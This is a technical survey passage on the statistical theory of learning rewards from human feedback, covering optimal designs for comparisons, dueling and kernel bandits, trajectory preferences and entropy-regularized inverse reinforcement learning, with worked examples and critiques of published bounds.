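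A less restricted reward is easier to learn here because F uses the inner product of the reward space, which divides the contribution of direction j by μ_r,ⱼ. If M stays the same, enlarging the reward class raises μ_r,ⱼ and so reduces the reward every policy can get from the rough directions. The developer has more to learn about the reward, but most of it now has less effect on how well a policy does.

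The result reverses if a policy's reward is its expected reward over responses. M must then multiply direction j by μ_r,ⱼ, so β_M = 2β_r and β = β_π + β_r. With β_π = 1.75, the exponents for the unit ball are:

| Definition of a policy's reward | β_r = 1 | β_r = 0.5 (larger reward class) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-space inner product, M the identity | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Expected reward over responses | 0.58 | 0.53 |

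Expected reward is the usual definition for language models, and under it a richer reward class requires more queries. The scaling law therefore doesn't support making a reward model larger to reduce the number of labels needed.

### The simulation and the kernel bandit comparison

Bhatia and colleagues tested the unit-ball rate with M the identity, β_π = 1.75 and β_r = 1, which gives β = 0.75 and a predicted exponent of −0.27. They varied n from 256 to 4,096, averaged over 10 runs and fitted an exponent of −0.28. When they raised the dimension from 32 to 8,192, the risk levelled off, at a lower value for larger n, as expected if the bound doesn't depend on dimension.

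They suggest that the bound may be minimax-optimal, but they do not prove a matching lower bound. The close agreement supports the analysis of this algorithm at one value of β, over a range in which the risk only halves.

The paper also compares its rate with an older bound for GP-UCB, an adaptive method that queries wherever an optimistic estimate of the reward is highest. The introduction gives the paper's rate as n^(−β/(β+2)), but a later section gives n^(−β/(β+1)). The theorem and its proof support the first version. The GP-UCB bound is n^(−(β−1)/(2(β+1))). At β = 2, the exponent is 1/2 for the paper's rate and 1/6 for the GP-UCB bound. The paper's slower rate for general policies, with exponent 1/4, also beats the GP-UCB bound.

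Their second comparison concerns kernel bandits, where the learner queries single points of a d-dimensional region to find the maximum of one unknown function. The usual benchmark is the Matérn kernel, whose parameter ν sets how smooth the function must be. The total regret over T queries grows as a power of T, and a power of 1 or more guarantees nothing. For ν = 2.5 and d = 2, the bounds are:

| Method | Power of T in the regret bound |
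|---|---|
| GP-UCB, older analysis | 1.05 |
| Bhatia and colleagues | 0.84 |
| GP-UCB, newer analysis | 0.72 |
| SupKernelUCB, a more complicated adaptive method | 0.64 |

*On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB* (Whitehouse, Wu and Ramdas, 2023) gives the newer analysis, which matches the strength of the ridge penalty to the smoothness of the kernel. Its power, (ν + 2d)/(2ν + 2d), is lower than that of Bhatia and colleagues for every ν above 3/2 and every d. Bhatia and colleagues had attributed their advantage over GP-UCB to a better algorithm rather than a gap in the analysis, but that gap was large, at least for Matérn kernels.

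Total regret counts every poor query, but in reward learning only the final choice matters. Vakili, Bouziani and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Order Simple Regret for Gaussian Process Bandits*, do better by that measure with a simpler design, also fixed in advance. They always query the point where the Gaussian process has the highest variance. With numerical scores, that variance depends on where earlier queries were but not on their results, so one can compute the whole list of queries beforehand. The regret of the final choice after N queries falls as N^(−ν/(2ν+d)), which matches the known lower bound up to logarithmic factors. In the example the exponent is 0.36, compared with 0.18 for Bhatia and colleagues.

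Fixing the queries in advance also gives a tighter bound. The noise in the scores is then independent of the query points, so the confidence interval at any one point is narrower than those used for adaptive methods.

The two exponents differ partly because Bhatia and colleagues bound the length of the whole error vector, while Vakili and colleagues bound the error at each point. Bounding each policy's error separately also helps with a finite list of K policies, if the developer can still query the leading directions. The estimated reward of any single policy then has a variance of at most τ²J/n, rather than τ²J²/n. Rebalancing the error terms gives an excess risk of order n^(−β/(2(β+1))), apart from a factor of √(log K). At β = 2, the exponent rises from 1/4 to 1/3.

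### What the assumptions require

When a policy gives one response per prompt, the developer knows M once the kernel is fixed. In a task with many steps, a policy's reward also depends on which situations it reaches, so M includes the dynamics of the environment. The theorems don't allow for errors in M.

Expected reward is linear in a policy's probabilities, since a policy that follows each of two others half the time earns the average of their expected rewards. It isn't linear in a network's weights. Linearity also fails if annotators judge a policy by its worst answer or by the variety of its answers.

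The hardest condition to meet is that the set of policies must contain a multiple of each direction the algorithm queries. With three responses, one such direction might be (1, −1, 0), and no probability distribution is a multiple of that. A developer could instead score the first two responses separately and subtract the scores, but this takes more queries and adds noise. Bhatia and colleagues mention that the condition can be relaxed but leave open whether similar bounds hold without it.

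Their own reduction from kernel bandits appears to violate this condition. The directions it needs are the eigenvectors of the kernel matrix. These generally combine the function's values at many points, but a bandit learner queries one point at a time. The 0.84 in the table therefore needs a further argument.

A comparison measures a difference directly. On the unit ball, an annotator could compare the policy along each direction j with its opposite n/J times. If ζ₁ is at most 1, the gap between the two is at most 2 and the curvature factor is at most 9.5. Converting each win rate into a gap then gives a variance of order J/n per direction, as with scores, and the squared error again falls as n^(−β/(β+2)). Bhatia and colleagues do not consider this case. The argument relies on the unit ball, so it doesn't cover comparisons between real answers, where the developer can use only the differences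 between the answers that were generated.

### Optimal designs for comparisons

With real answers, the developer starts from a finite pool of pairs. Let z be the feature difference of a pair, as in the linear model, and let the design give each pair a share D(z) of the labels. The matrix

V = Σ D(z) zzᵀ

then describes what the labels cover. For answers of similar quality, the variance of a pair's estimated gap is about 4zᵀV⁻¹z/n. A G-optimal design minimizes the largest value of zᵀV⁻¹z in the pool.

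That largest value can't be below d, the number of features, because the average of zᵀV⁻¹z under the design is always d, as in the proof for linear rewards. By the Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem, the best design reaches exactly d and is also the D-optimal design, which maximizes log det V. So no pair in the pool has a variance above about 4d/n, however large the pool is. The design depends only on the features, so the developer can compute it before collecting any labels.

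*Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha et al., 2024) extends the theorem to lists of answers that people score or rank. It also shows how uniform sampling can fail. In a version of its example with pairs, 999 of 1,000 pairs have the same feature difference, and only the last pair involves another feature. If a developer spreads 10,000 labels evenly, the last pair gets 10, and its gap has a standard error of about 0.63. The optimal design gives that pair 5,000 labels, which reduces its standard error to 0.028 and raises the standard error for the other pairs only from 0.020 to 0.028.

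*Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) bounds the regret of such a design for Bradley-Terry comparisons with a linear reward. Regret here is the true reward lost on the worst prompt when the policy picks the answer with the highest estimated reward. After n comparisons, it is at most of order d/√n, up to logarithms, if n is at least d². No method can do better than order d/√n on every pool. The constant is about 30 in the upper bound and 0.0017 in the lower one, so the bounds determine the rate but not the number of labels needed.

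The rate also overstates the error for a pool of moderate size. With L candidate pairs, large-sample theory gives a worst error of order √(d · log L/n). For d = 1,000 features and a million pairs, √(d · log L) is about 120, compared with 1,000 for d.

The most useful pairs to label often don't contain the best answers, because two excellent answers with nearly the same features give a small z and so little information about the reward. The guarantee also requires the whole pool of prompts and answers in advance. Scheid and colleagues prove that if an adversary reveals them one at a time, no method is guaranteed to have regret that goes to zero.

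### Computing a design and rounding it

The standard way to compute a design is the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which repeatedly finds the pair with the largest zᵀV⁻¹z and shifts some of the labels to it. Each step searches the whole pool, which is slow when labellers rank several answers at once, since 100 answers give 3.9 million possible lists of four. *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (2024) develops a randomized version for such large pools.

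A design assigns each pair a fraction of the labels, and the developer has to round the resulting counts to whole numbers. With d features, some optimal design uses at most d(d + 1)/2 different pairs, so rounding up adds at most that many labels. This bound is small for a few dozen features, but it is 8.4 million labels for 4,096 features.

In a kernel space the number of features is effectively infinite. Adding λ times the identity to V solves part of the problem. At the design that maximizes log det(V + λI), the largest value of zᵀ(V + λI)⁻¹z is the effective dimension N(λ) of that design. Rounding remains difficult. *High-Dimensional Experimental Design and Kernel Bandits* (Camilleri, Katz-Samuels and Jamieson, 2021) develops a procedure for budgets much smaller than d, but its results are for numerical scores.

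### Designing for the final policy

A G-optimal design limits the error on every pair in the pool, including pairs with answers that the trained policy will almost never give. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) instead choose pairs to improve the final policy. They fit the policy to the comparisons by direct preference optimization and measure its shortfall on the KL-penalized objective.

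They prove upper and lower bounds on the shortfall, both of order tr(I·V⁻¹)/n. V is defined as before, with gradients in place of features if the model is nonlinear. I is the Fisher information of the best policy, which measures how much its probabilities change with each parameter. The shortfall shrinks as 1/n rather than 1/√n because the KL penalty makes the objective smooth around its maximum, so a small error in the policy lowers the objective by only about the square of the error, as on the unit ball.

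For a plain list of answers to one prompt, the trace is proportional to

Σ pⱼpₖRⱼₖ, summed over pairs of answers,

where pⱼ is the best policy's probability of answer j and Rⱼₖ is the effective resistance between two answers in the comparison graph. Suppose the best policy gives two of 100 answers 45% probability each and divides the rest evenly among the other 98:

| Design | Share of labels on the two likely answers | Value of the sum |
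|---|---|---|
| All pairs equally often | 0.02% | 29 |
| Pairs drawn from the best policy's own answers | 68% | 29 |
| Every answer against one likely answer, with the best weights | 14% | 13 |

The third design needs less than half as many labels as the other two. Drawing pairs from the policy puts too many labels on the two likely answers, and uniform sampling puts too few. In simulations by Han, Goyal and Ma, drawing pairs from the starting policy did worse than uniform sampling, perhaps because it rarely compared the unlikely answers.

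The best policy is unknown before labelling, so they compute the design from the starting model. They prove that this loses little if training doesn't move the parameters far. In a simulation with 12 features and 200 prompts, the design's shortfall was 4% to 44% smaller than that of Mukherjee and colleagues' D-optimal method, depending on the budget.

They also trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on 50% or 60% of the 160,800 comparisons in Anthropic's HH dataset. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the model did better when trained on pairs chosen by the design than on arbitrary ones. The dataset supplied the pairs, so this experiment didn't test the main proposal, which is to generate many answers per prompt and label only the most informative pairs.

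### What a fixed design cannot take into account

None of these designs for comparisons accounts for how lopsided labellers' preferences are on each pair. V gives a pair that splits labellers evenly the same weight as one on which 99% agree, and the difference in information appears only in the theorems' constants. A developer who knew the reward gaps could move labels to closer pairs. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning (2026)* describes a design that also divides by the true gap, because ranking a close pair requires a more precise estimate.

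The gaps become known only as labels arrive. For comparisons in a kernel space, Kayal and colleagues prove that the number of labels needed to find a nearly optimal answer is of the same order as for numerical scores, without the large curvature factor. Their method picks the most uncertain pairs, as Vakili and colleagues do for single points. Unlike a design fixed entirely in advance, it works in rounds and drops answers that are unlikely to be the best, so later comparisons are between answers of similar quality.

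## Choosing comparisons one at a time

In adaptive querying, the learner uses all the labels so far to pick the next pair of answers to compare. If most of 100 candidate answers are clearly bad, it can stop including the bad ones in comparisons. At step t the learner picks two answers, x_t and x_t′, and a person marks the better one. Theorists call this a dueling bandit problem, or preferential Bayesian optimization when the reward lies in a kernel space. Most theorems treat a single prompt, so r(x) here is the reward of answer x.

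The usual measure of performance is the cumulative regret after T comparisons,

R(T) = Σ [r(x*) − (r(x_t) + r(x_t′))/2],

where x* is the best answer. It suits problems in which people have to live with the options they compare, such as room temperatures. A bound on R(T) also limits the regret of a final choice. An answer picked at random from all those compared has an expected regret of R(T)/T, which goes to zero if R(T) grows more slowly than T.

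### Confidence sets

The choice of the next comparison depends on which rewards the labels have not yet ruled out. A confidence set is a set of rewards that contains the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. One kind consists of all rewards whose log-likelihood is within a threshold of the maximum. If 60 of 100 labels on a single pair favor A, the standard 95% threshold of 1.92 gives a set of reward gaps from about 0.01 to 0.81.

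The other kind puts an interval around the estimate for each pair. Let z be a pair of answers, D(z) its true reward gap and D̂(z) the gap from kernel logistic regression. The uncertainty s(z) after n comparisons is given by

s(z)² = k_D(z, z) − k_n(z)ᵀ(K + λκI)⁻¹k_n(z),

where k_n(z) lists the difference-kernel values between z and the n compared pairs. Here κ is the curvature factor at the largest true gap (and no longer connectivity). Kayal and colleagues proved that if the choice of pairs doesn't depend on the labels, then for any one pair, with probability at least 1 − δ,

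|σ(D̂(z)) − σ(D(z))| ≤ ¼ · (B + √(κ log(2/δ)/(2λ))) · s(z),

where B bounds the norm of the reward. If all n labels are on one pair, s(z) is about √(λκ/n), and the noise term becomes (κ/4)√(log(2/δ)/(2n)). When all answers are equally good, κ is 4 and this is exactly Hoeffding's bound. When the largest gap is 5, κ is 150 and the interval is 38 times as wide as Hoeffding's.

The interval has to be even wider if the choice of pairs depends on earlier labels. An answer that loses its first few comparisons by bad luck may never be compared again, leaving its estimate too low. Proofs for adaptive methods usually allow for this by bounding the error in every direction of the kernel space at once. This multiplies the width by about √Γ(T), where Γ(T) is the maximum information gain.

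### Maximum information gain

The maximum information gain is

Γ(T) = max ½ log det(I + K/λ),

with the maximum taken over all choices of T pairs. Under a Gaussian-process prior, it is the most that T numerical scores with noise variance λ could reveal about the reward. *Consequences of Kernel Regularity for Bandit Optimization* (2025) traces its role in regret bounds to a link with the posterior variances. The determinant factors into one term per query:

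½ log det(I + K/λ) = ½ Σ log(1 + s_(t−1)(z_t)²/λ),

where s_(t−1)(z_t) is the uncertainty about the pair at step t just before its label arrives, computed with noise variance λ. The squared uncertainties therefore add up to at most a constant times Γ(T), whichever pairs the learner picks. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the uncertainties themselves add up to at most order √(TΓ(T)). If the regret at each step is at most w times the uncertainty, the total regret is of order w√(TΓ(T)). Much of the difference between the bounds below lies in w.

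If the kernel's eigenvalues fall as j^(−b), Γ(T) grows as T^(1/b), up to logarithmic factors. The effective dimension grows at the same rate when the penalty per label is λ/T. For a linear kernel in d dimensions, Γ(T) is of order d log T, and for a Gaussian kernel it is a power of log T. A Matérn kernel with smoothness ν has b = 1 + 2ν/d, so Γ(T) grows as T^(d/(2ν+d)).

Take ν = 2.5 and d = 1. Then b = 6, and the information gain is of order T^(1/6). If w is constant, the regret is of order

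√(T · T^(1/6)) = T^(7/12).

The average regret per comparison falls as T^(−5/12), so halving it takes 5.3 times as many comparisons. The best algorithms that learn from numerical scores have this √(TΓ(T)) bound, and the question is whether algorithms that learn from comparisons can match it.

### The first bounds for comparisons

*Principled Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gave the first bound on cumulative regret for comparisons over a continuous set of options. Its method compares each new option with the previous one, and picks the new option that has the largest possible advantage under any reward in a likelihood-based confidence set. The threshold of that set grows as √(TΓ(T)), assuming the complexity of the reward class is of order Γ(T). Since w is the square root of the threshold, the regret is of order (TΓ(T))^(3/4).

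Pásztor and colleagues chose both options together by treating the choice as a game. They picked the first option to maximize a lower confidence bound on its probability of winning, and the second to minimize that bound. In their analysis, w is of order κ²√Γ(T), which gives a regret of order κ²Γ(T)√T. Kayal and colleagues then removed the extra √Γ(T) and the κ² from the regret bound.

| Result | Regret bound | Power of T, d = 1 | Power of T, d = 2 | Power of T, d = 5 |
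|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | (TΓ)^(3/4) | 0.88 | 0.96 | 1.13 |
| Pásztor and colleagues | κ²Γ√T | 0.67 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Kayal and colleagues | √(TΓ) | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.75 |

The powers are for ν = 2.5 and leave out logarithms. At d = 5, only the third power is below 1, so only the third bound guarantees that average regret shrinks toward zero. At d = 1, halving the average regret takes 256 times as many comparisons under the first bound, 8 times under the second and 5.3 times under the third.

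### Learning in rounds

The algorithm of Kayal and colleagues divides the T comparisons into rounds. The first round has √T comparisons, and each later round has √(NT), where N is the size of the round before. With T = 10,000, the rounds have 100, 1,000, 3,163 and 5,625 comparisons, and a fifth uses the remaining 112. Each round works as follows:

1. Among the answers still in play, repeatedly query the pair with the largest uncertainty s(z).
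2. At the end of the round, fit the reward to that round's labels alone.
3. Drop every answer that, even at the top of its confidence interval, has less than a 50% chance of beating some other answer.

Since the uncertainty doesn't depend on the labels, the narrower confidence interval applies within each round. The method adapts only between rounds.

The sizes of the rounds balance the regret. After a round of N comparisons, the surviving answers are within about √(Γ/N) of the best. The next round has √(NT) comparisons, so it adds regret of about

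√(NT) · √(Γ/N) = √(TΓ).

Every round after the first adds about the same amount of regret, and the number of rounds grows only as log log T. The first round adds little because Kayal and colleagues measure regret in choice probabilities, so one comparison can add at most ½.

The proof uses the curvature factor κ only for the first round, when the algorithm may compare an excellent answer with a terrible one. For later rounds it replaces κ with 6, which is valid if no two surviving answers differ in reward by more than 1.32, meaning that at most 79% of people prefer one to the other. The first round must be long enough to ensure this, so the theorem holds only when T is above some constant T₀.

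That constant can be very large. Suppose two answers have a reward gap of 5, so that 99.3% of people prefer the better one. By Hoeffding's bound, about 30 labels are enough to drop the worse answer with 95% confidence. With Kayal and colleagues' interval, it takes about 43,000, even without the penalty term. The first round has only √T comparisons, so T would have to be nearly 2 billion for that round to provide enough labels. The factor κ no longer appears in the rate, but it still affects how many labels are needed before the rate applies.

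### In what sense comparisons cost no more than scores

With a Matérn kernel, the algorithm needs on the order of (1/ε)^(2+d/ν) comparisons, up to logarithmic factors, to find an answer within ε of the best. In the example, that is ε^(−2.4). Scarlett and colleagues proved in 2017 that learning from numerical scores requires at least this order of labels. So once T is above T₀, comparisons and scores need the same number of labels up to constants and logarithmic factors. One score may still be as informative as several comparisons, or one comparison as several scores, depending on how noisy each is.

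Kayal and colleagues call the match informal because the lower bound assumes scores with Gaussian noise. A Bradley-Terry label is equivalent to drawing two scores with Gumbel noise, a skewed distribution, and reporting which is higher. Any method for comparisons can therefore run on such scores, using two per comparison. The difference in noise probably doesn't affect the match. Lower bounds of this type generally depend on the noise only through KL divergence, and by that measure a comparison separates two possible gaps no better than a score of the gap with Gaussian noise of variance 4.

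In experiments averaged over 60 runs, the algorithm had lower regret than the method of Pásztor and colleagues on every test function and on the restaurant ratings. Its average regret stayed roughly level within each round and dropped sharply at the end, when the algorithm discarded the bad options.

### Beyond kernels

Ben Yahmed and colleagues later extended the theory to general classes of rewards. Their algorithm, GINOP, picks the pair that maximizes

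r̂(x) + r̂(x′) + ω(x, x′),

where r̂ is the maximum-likelihood reward and ω is the largest disagreement about the pair's reward gap among the rewards in the confidence set. The first two terms favor good answers, and ω favors pairs about which the labels are still inconclusive. Since ω is zero when x = x′, the algorithm has a reason to compare different answers until it is nearly certain.

GINOP limits the effect of κ without elimination rounds. If a pair has regret ρ, its two answers fall short of the best by 2ρ in total, so the gap between them is at most 2ρ. Lopsided comparisons therefore have high regret, and an algorithm with low total regret can't make many. As a result, κ appears only in a term that grows more slowly than the leading one, at least for linear rewards.

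The general bound uses a version of the eluder dimension in place of the information gain. This is the length of the longest sequence of pairs in which, for each new pair, some reward nearly agrees with the truth on all the earlier pairs but not on the new one. For linear rewards in d dimensions, the regret is of order d√T + κd³, up to logarithms. Li, Zhao and Gu proved a lower bound of order d√T in 2024, so the leading term cannot be improved by more than logarithmic factors.

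For kernel rewards, Ben Yahmed and colleagues give an upper bound of order Γ√T + κΓ³ but no lower bound. In the example with ν = 2.5 and d = 1, this is T^(2/3) + κT^(1/2), which is weaker than the T^(7/12) bound of Kayal and colleagues. The second term is smaller than the first only if ν is above 3d/2. The derivation uses the growth rate of Γ(T) for a fixed λ, but the theorem sets λ proportional to 1/T². With λ that small, the standard bound on Γ(T) in the example grows as T^(1/2) instead of T^(1/6), so the exponent 2/3 needs a further argument. The linear result is unaffected because λ changes only a logarithm there.

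The constants are too large to use directly. With rewards between −1 and 1, 100 labels and δ = 0.05, the threshold for the confidence set is at least 900. The log-likelihoods of two such rewards can't differ by more than 200 on 100 labels, so the set excludes none of them. In simulations with 30 options and 2,000 comparisons, GINOP had lower regret than the methods of Xu and colleagues and of Pásztor and colleagues, and about the same regret as the method that works in rounds. That is compatible with either exponent, since T^(2/3) and T^(7/12) differ by a factor of just 1.9 at T = 2,000.

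### One label for a whole trajectory

In many tasks a person judges a sequence of actions, such as a robot's attempt to cross a room. Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026), in *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, study this kind of feedback in a Markov decision process (MDP), in which each action earns a reward and leads to a new state at random. In each of K episodes, the learner runs two policies for H steps from the same starting state and gets one label showing which run was preferred. The probability of each label follows the Bradley-Terry model, applied to the difference in total reward between the two runs. They assume that both the reward and the transition probabilities lie in a kernel space.

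One label can still teach the learner about individual steps, because the total reward is a sum. Let z_h and z_h′ be the state and action at step h of the two trajectories. The difference in total reward is

⟨r, Σ_h [k(·, z_h) − k(·, z_h′)]⟩,

so kernel logistic regression works as before, with the sum as the feature of the pair. Different pairs of trajectories combine the steps differently, which lets the fit separate their rewards.

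Exploration is harder with trajectories than with single actions because the uncertainty about a trajectory's reward depends on all its steps, and the learner doesn't know which states it will reach when it picks the first action. Pavlovic and colleagues therefore add random noise from a Gaussian process to the estimated reward. The noise varies most in directions with little data. Each of the two policies gets its own noise and picks the actions with the highest estimated value.

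To estimate values, the algorithm works backwards from the last step. At each step it predicts the value of the next state by kernel ridge regression, using the value function it has just estimated for the following step. That function depends on the same data as the regression, so the confidence interval has to hold for every value function that the algorithm might produce. The width of the interval depends on how many such functions there are, and this is why the norm of the estimator matters. The logarithm of the number of functions needed to approximate them all to within ε includes a term of order

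(R²/ε²)^(1/(b−1)),

where R is the largest norm of an estimate. With ν = 2.5, making R ten times larger multiplies this term by 2.5 if d = 1, but by 100 million if d = 20.

Pavlovic and colleagues keep R small by using a strong penalty. When the loss is written as a sum, their penalty grows as K^(2/(b+1)), while the best penalty for estimating the reward alone grows as K^(1/(b+1)). The stronger penalty increases the bias but narrows the confidence intervals. The random noise has no finite norm in the kernel space, so they show instead that, with high probability, the noise stays close to a function whose norm is not too large.

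For large K, the regret is at most of order

κH^(2.5) · K^(1 − (b−1)²/(2b(b+1))).

In the example with b = 6, this is K^0.70, and halving the average regret per episode takes about ten times as many labels. With ν = 2.5 and d = 5, it is K^0.92, and halving the average regret takes about 4,100 times as many labels. The exponent is below 1 for every Matérn kernel, which no earlier result for preferences in kernel MDPs had achieved. The algorithm runs in polynomial time. Pavlovic and colleagues leave open whether the rate is the best possible.

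The factor κ remains in front of the bound. If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, the total rewards of two trajectories of H steps can differ by up to H, so κ is about e^H, or 22,000 for ten steps. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines randomized exploration with experimental design, and even for linear rewards, the squared radius of its confidence set is proportional to κ.

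Unknown transitions alone do not explain the slower rate. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity in Reward-Free Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Kayal, Vakili and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that explores without any reward and is then given the exact reward. In the one-dimensional example, the number of episodes it needs grows as ε^(−2.4), the same rate as for single actions, compared with about ε^(−3.4) for trajectory preferences. The difference must come from having only one label per pair of trajectories, or from a proof that gives a looser bound than necessary.

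### When adaptive querying helps

Adaptive querying doesn't improve the worst-case exponent for the final choice. With numerical scores, a list of queries fixed in advance already reaches T^(−5/12) in the example. With comparisons, adaptive querying can still help because the learner can move to pairs of similar quality, where labels carry more information about the gap, and because many problems are easier than the worst case.

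Suppose 90 of 100 answers are far worse than the other ten. A few comparisons of each are enough to drop the 90. The number of labels needed for a given accuracy per answer is proportional to the number of answers, so ranking the remaining ten takes about a tenth as many labels as ranking all 100 to the same accuracy. If all 100 answers are about equally good, none can be dropped early, and choosing comparisons one at a time saves few labels. It also saves few if the developer wants an accurate reward for every answer, because the uncertainty s(z) doesn't depend on the labellers' choices.

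Human labelling is too slow for fully sequential methods to be practical. At one minute each, 10,000 comparisons in sequence take a week without a break. If 100 people work in parallel, the learner has to pick each pair without knowing the other 99 pending answers. Choosing pairs in batches avoids most of this problem, since labellers can judge all the pairs in a batch at the same time. The schedule above needs five batches for 10,000 comparisons and at most six for a million. A late label doesn't affect the other pairs in its batch, but it delays the start of the next one. *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2026) derives confidence bounds for methods that pick new pairs while earlier labels are still missing.

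Memory is another constraint. Xu and colleagues note that people can judge a room temperature only by experiencing it, so comparing two new temperatures takes two trials. Comparing each new temperature with the previous one takes only one trial, if people remember the previous temperature accurately.

Adaptive methods also make the questions harder, because labellers see more nearly tied pairs as bad answers drop out. In theory, these pairs are the most informative, but this assumes that people notice small differences. If they don't, their default tendencies may determine most of the later labels, and the learner may then eliminate the better answers with high confidence.

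The resulting dataset is also harder to reuse because it contains few comparisons among the answers that the learner dropped early. If a developer later trains a different model that produces such answers, the old labels will provide little evidence about which are better.

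## Learning rewards from demonstrations

Developers can also estimate a reward by recording what people do instead of asking them questions. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that explains a set of demonstrations, such as a driver's turns on many trips through a city. Each demonstration is a sequence of states x and actions y, and the demonstrator's policy π(y | x) is the probability of taking action y in state x.

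With enough demonstrations, one can estimate the policy accurately in the states the demonstrator visits. Inferring the reward from the policy is harder, because many rewards lead to the same behaviour.

### Why one policy fits many rewards

Suppose first that the demonstrator always takes the action with the highest total reward, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ. A reward r explains this behaviour if some function V satisfies

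r(x, y) + γE[V(x′)] ≤ V(x)

for every state and action, with equality for the actions that the demonstrator takes. Here x′ is the next state, and V(x) is the largest total reward obtainable from x. A reward of zero meets these conditions for any behaviour, with V = 0. If r meets them, so does every positive multiple of r. Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces*, derive conditions of this kind for continuous states and actions. They add a linear normalization constraint to exclude trivial solutions, but excluding the zero reward doesn't by itself leave only one candidate.

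Noise in the demonstrator's choices helps, as it does with comparisons. The usual model is

π(y | x) = exp(Q(x, y)/α) / Σ exp(Q(x, y″)/α), where Q(x, y) = r(x, y) + γE[V(x′)]

and the sum runs over all actions y″. Q is the action value, which includes later rewards, and the temperature α sets how random the choices are. A demonstrator who maximizes total reward plus α times the entropy of the policy behaves in exactly this way, with V(x) = α log Σ exp(Q(x, y)/α). Researchers call this version entropy-regularized. A reward of zero now predicts that every action is equally likely, so it no longer explains all behaviour.

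The reward is still not unique. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the rewards compatible with π are exactly those of the form

r(x, y) = α log π(y | x) + f(x) − γE[f(x′)],

where f can be essentially any function of the state. To see why all of these work, set V = f. The action value is then α log π(y | x) + f(x), which gives back the choice probabilities π and the value f(x).

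If the task has only one decision, the last term disappears and the ambiguity is a shift f(x), which comparisons within a prompt also cannot determine. In longer tasks, the last term depends on the action because the action affects x′. The demonstrations then do not determine even the relative rewards of two actions in the same state.

As an example, suppose that a person in a two-room flat stays or changes rooms with equal probability at every step. With α = 1 and γ = 0.9, both of these rewards explain the behaviour perfectly:

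| Action | Reward if f = 0 in both rooms | Reward if f = 10 in room 1 and 0 in room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in room 1 | −0.69 | 0.31 |
| Leave room 1 | −0.69 | 9.31 |
| Stay in room 2 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Leave room 2 | −0.69 | −9.69 |

In the last column, leaving room 1 earns 9 more than staying. But staying keeps the person in the more valuable room, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the two options are worth the same.

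Someone who only wants to imitate the person in the same flat can ignore the difference between the two rewards, but it matters once the circumstances change. If the door of room 2 jams, a person with the first reward still tries it half the time. A person with the second reward tries it only about once in 8,000 steps, because they would lose 9 in reward and gain nothing.

### Normalizations that pick one reward

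One way to get a unique answer is to fix the value of a reference action. Li, Yang and Wang, in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, assume that some action y₀ has an action value of zero in every state. The ratio of choice probabilities then gives every other action value, since Q(x, y) = α log[π(y | x)/π(y₀ | x)], and the rewards follow from the definition of Q.

This assumption is stronger than giving y₀ an immediate reward of zero, because Q also includes later rewards. If the true value of y₀ varies from state to state, the method recovers a different compatible reward. When γ = 1 and the task has a fixed number of steps, the extra terms f(x) − E[f(x′)] cancel over the course of the task, except for a constant that depends on the starting state, so both rewards have the same best policy. When γ is below 1, the terms may not cancel, because Li, Yang and Wang judge the final policy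 by its undiscounted reward.

Belomestny and colleagues instead choose the compatible reward with the smallest average square over the states and actions that the demonstrator visits. For the person in the two-room flat, this reward is zero everywhere, with f = 6.93 in both rooms. The estimate converges to zero even if the person's true reward is the one in the last column. The choice gives the estimator a definite target, but it can't identify the person's true reward.

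Both approaches also require a known temperature, α. Doubling α and the reward together leaves every choice probability unchanged, so a learner can't tell from behaviour alone whether a demonstrator has strong preferences and follows them carelessly or has weak preferences and follows them carefully. Belomestny and colleagues assume that the learner knows α, and Li, Yang and Wang set it to 1.

### A kernel estimator for demonstrations

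The method of Li, Yang and Wang estimates action values first and rewards second. The data are n demonstrations of H steps each, all from one person. For each step h, working backwards from the last, the algorithm does the following:

1. It fits the action values Q̂ₕ by kernel logistic regression, maximizing the average of Q(xᵢ, yᵢ) − log Σ exp Q(xᵢ, y) over functions in the kernel space. With two actions, this is the likelihood for comparisons, with the action taken as the winner.
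2. It converts Q̂ₕ into estimated choice probabilities π̂ₕ and a state value V̂ₕ(x) = Σ π̂ₕ(y | x) Q̂ₕ(x, y).
3. For each demonstration it computes the target tᵢ = Q̂ₕ(xᵢ, yᵢ) − γV̂ₕ₊₁(xᵢ′), where xᵢ′ is the next state in the data.
4. It fits the reward r̂ₕ to these targets by kernel ridge regression with penalty λ‖r‖².

The third step rearranges the Bellman equation, the definition of Q given above. If the demonstrator takes an action 73% of the time and the reference action 27% of the time, the action's estimated value is 1. If the next state has an estimated value of 0.6 and γ = 1, the target for the reward is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The target is noisy because the next state is random, but the regression averages over many demonstrations, so the learner doesn't need to know the transition probabilities.

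For a state and action z = (x, y), the error bound has the form

|r̂ₕ(z) − rₕ(z)| ≤ C · u(z) · √(H²Γ(n) + λR² + ζ²).

The factor u(z) is the kernel uncertainty about z given the demonstrated states and actions, divided by √λ. It is large for actions unlike those in the data. Under the square root, the term with the information gain Γ(n) comes from the randomness of the transitions. The term λR², where R bounds the norm of the reward, is the bias from the penalty. The last term, ζ², is the error from the logistic regression. It grows with the complexity of the kernel class, and ζ contains a factor He^H.

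### Exponential dependence on the horizon

The factor e^H appears here, as in comparisons of whole trajectories, because the values of two actions can differ by as much as H over H steps. A demonstrator takes an action that is worse by H only about once for every e^H times they take the better one. Unless similar actions provide evidence, no method can learn how bad the worse action is from fewer than about e^H visits.

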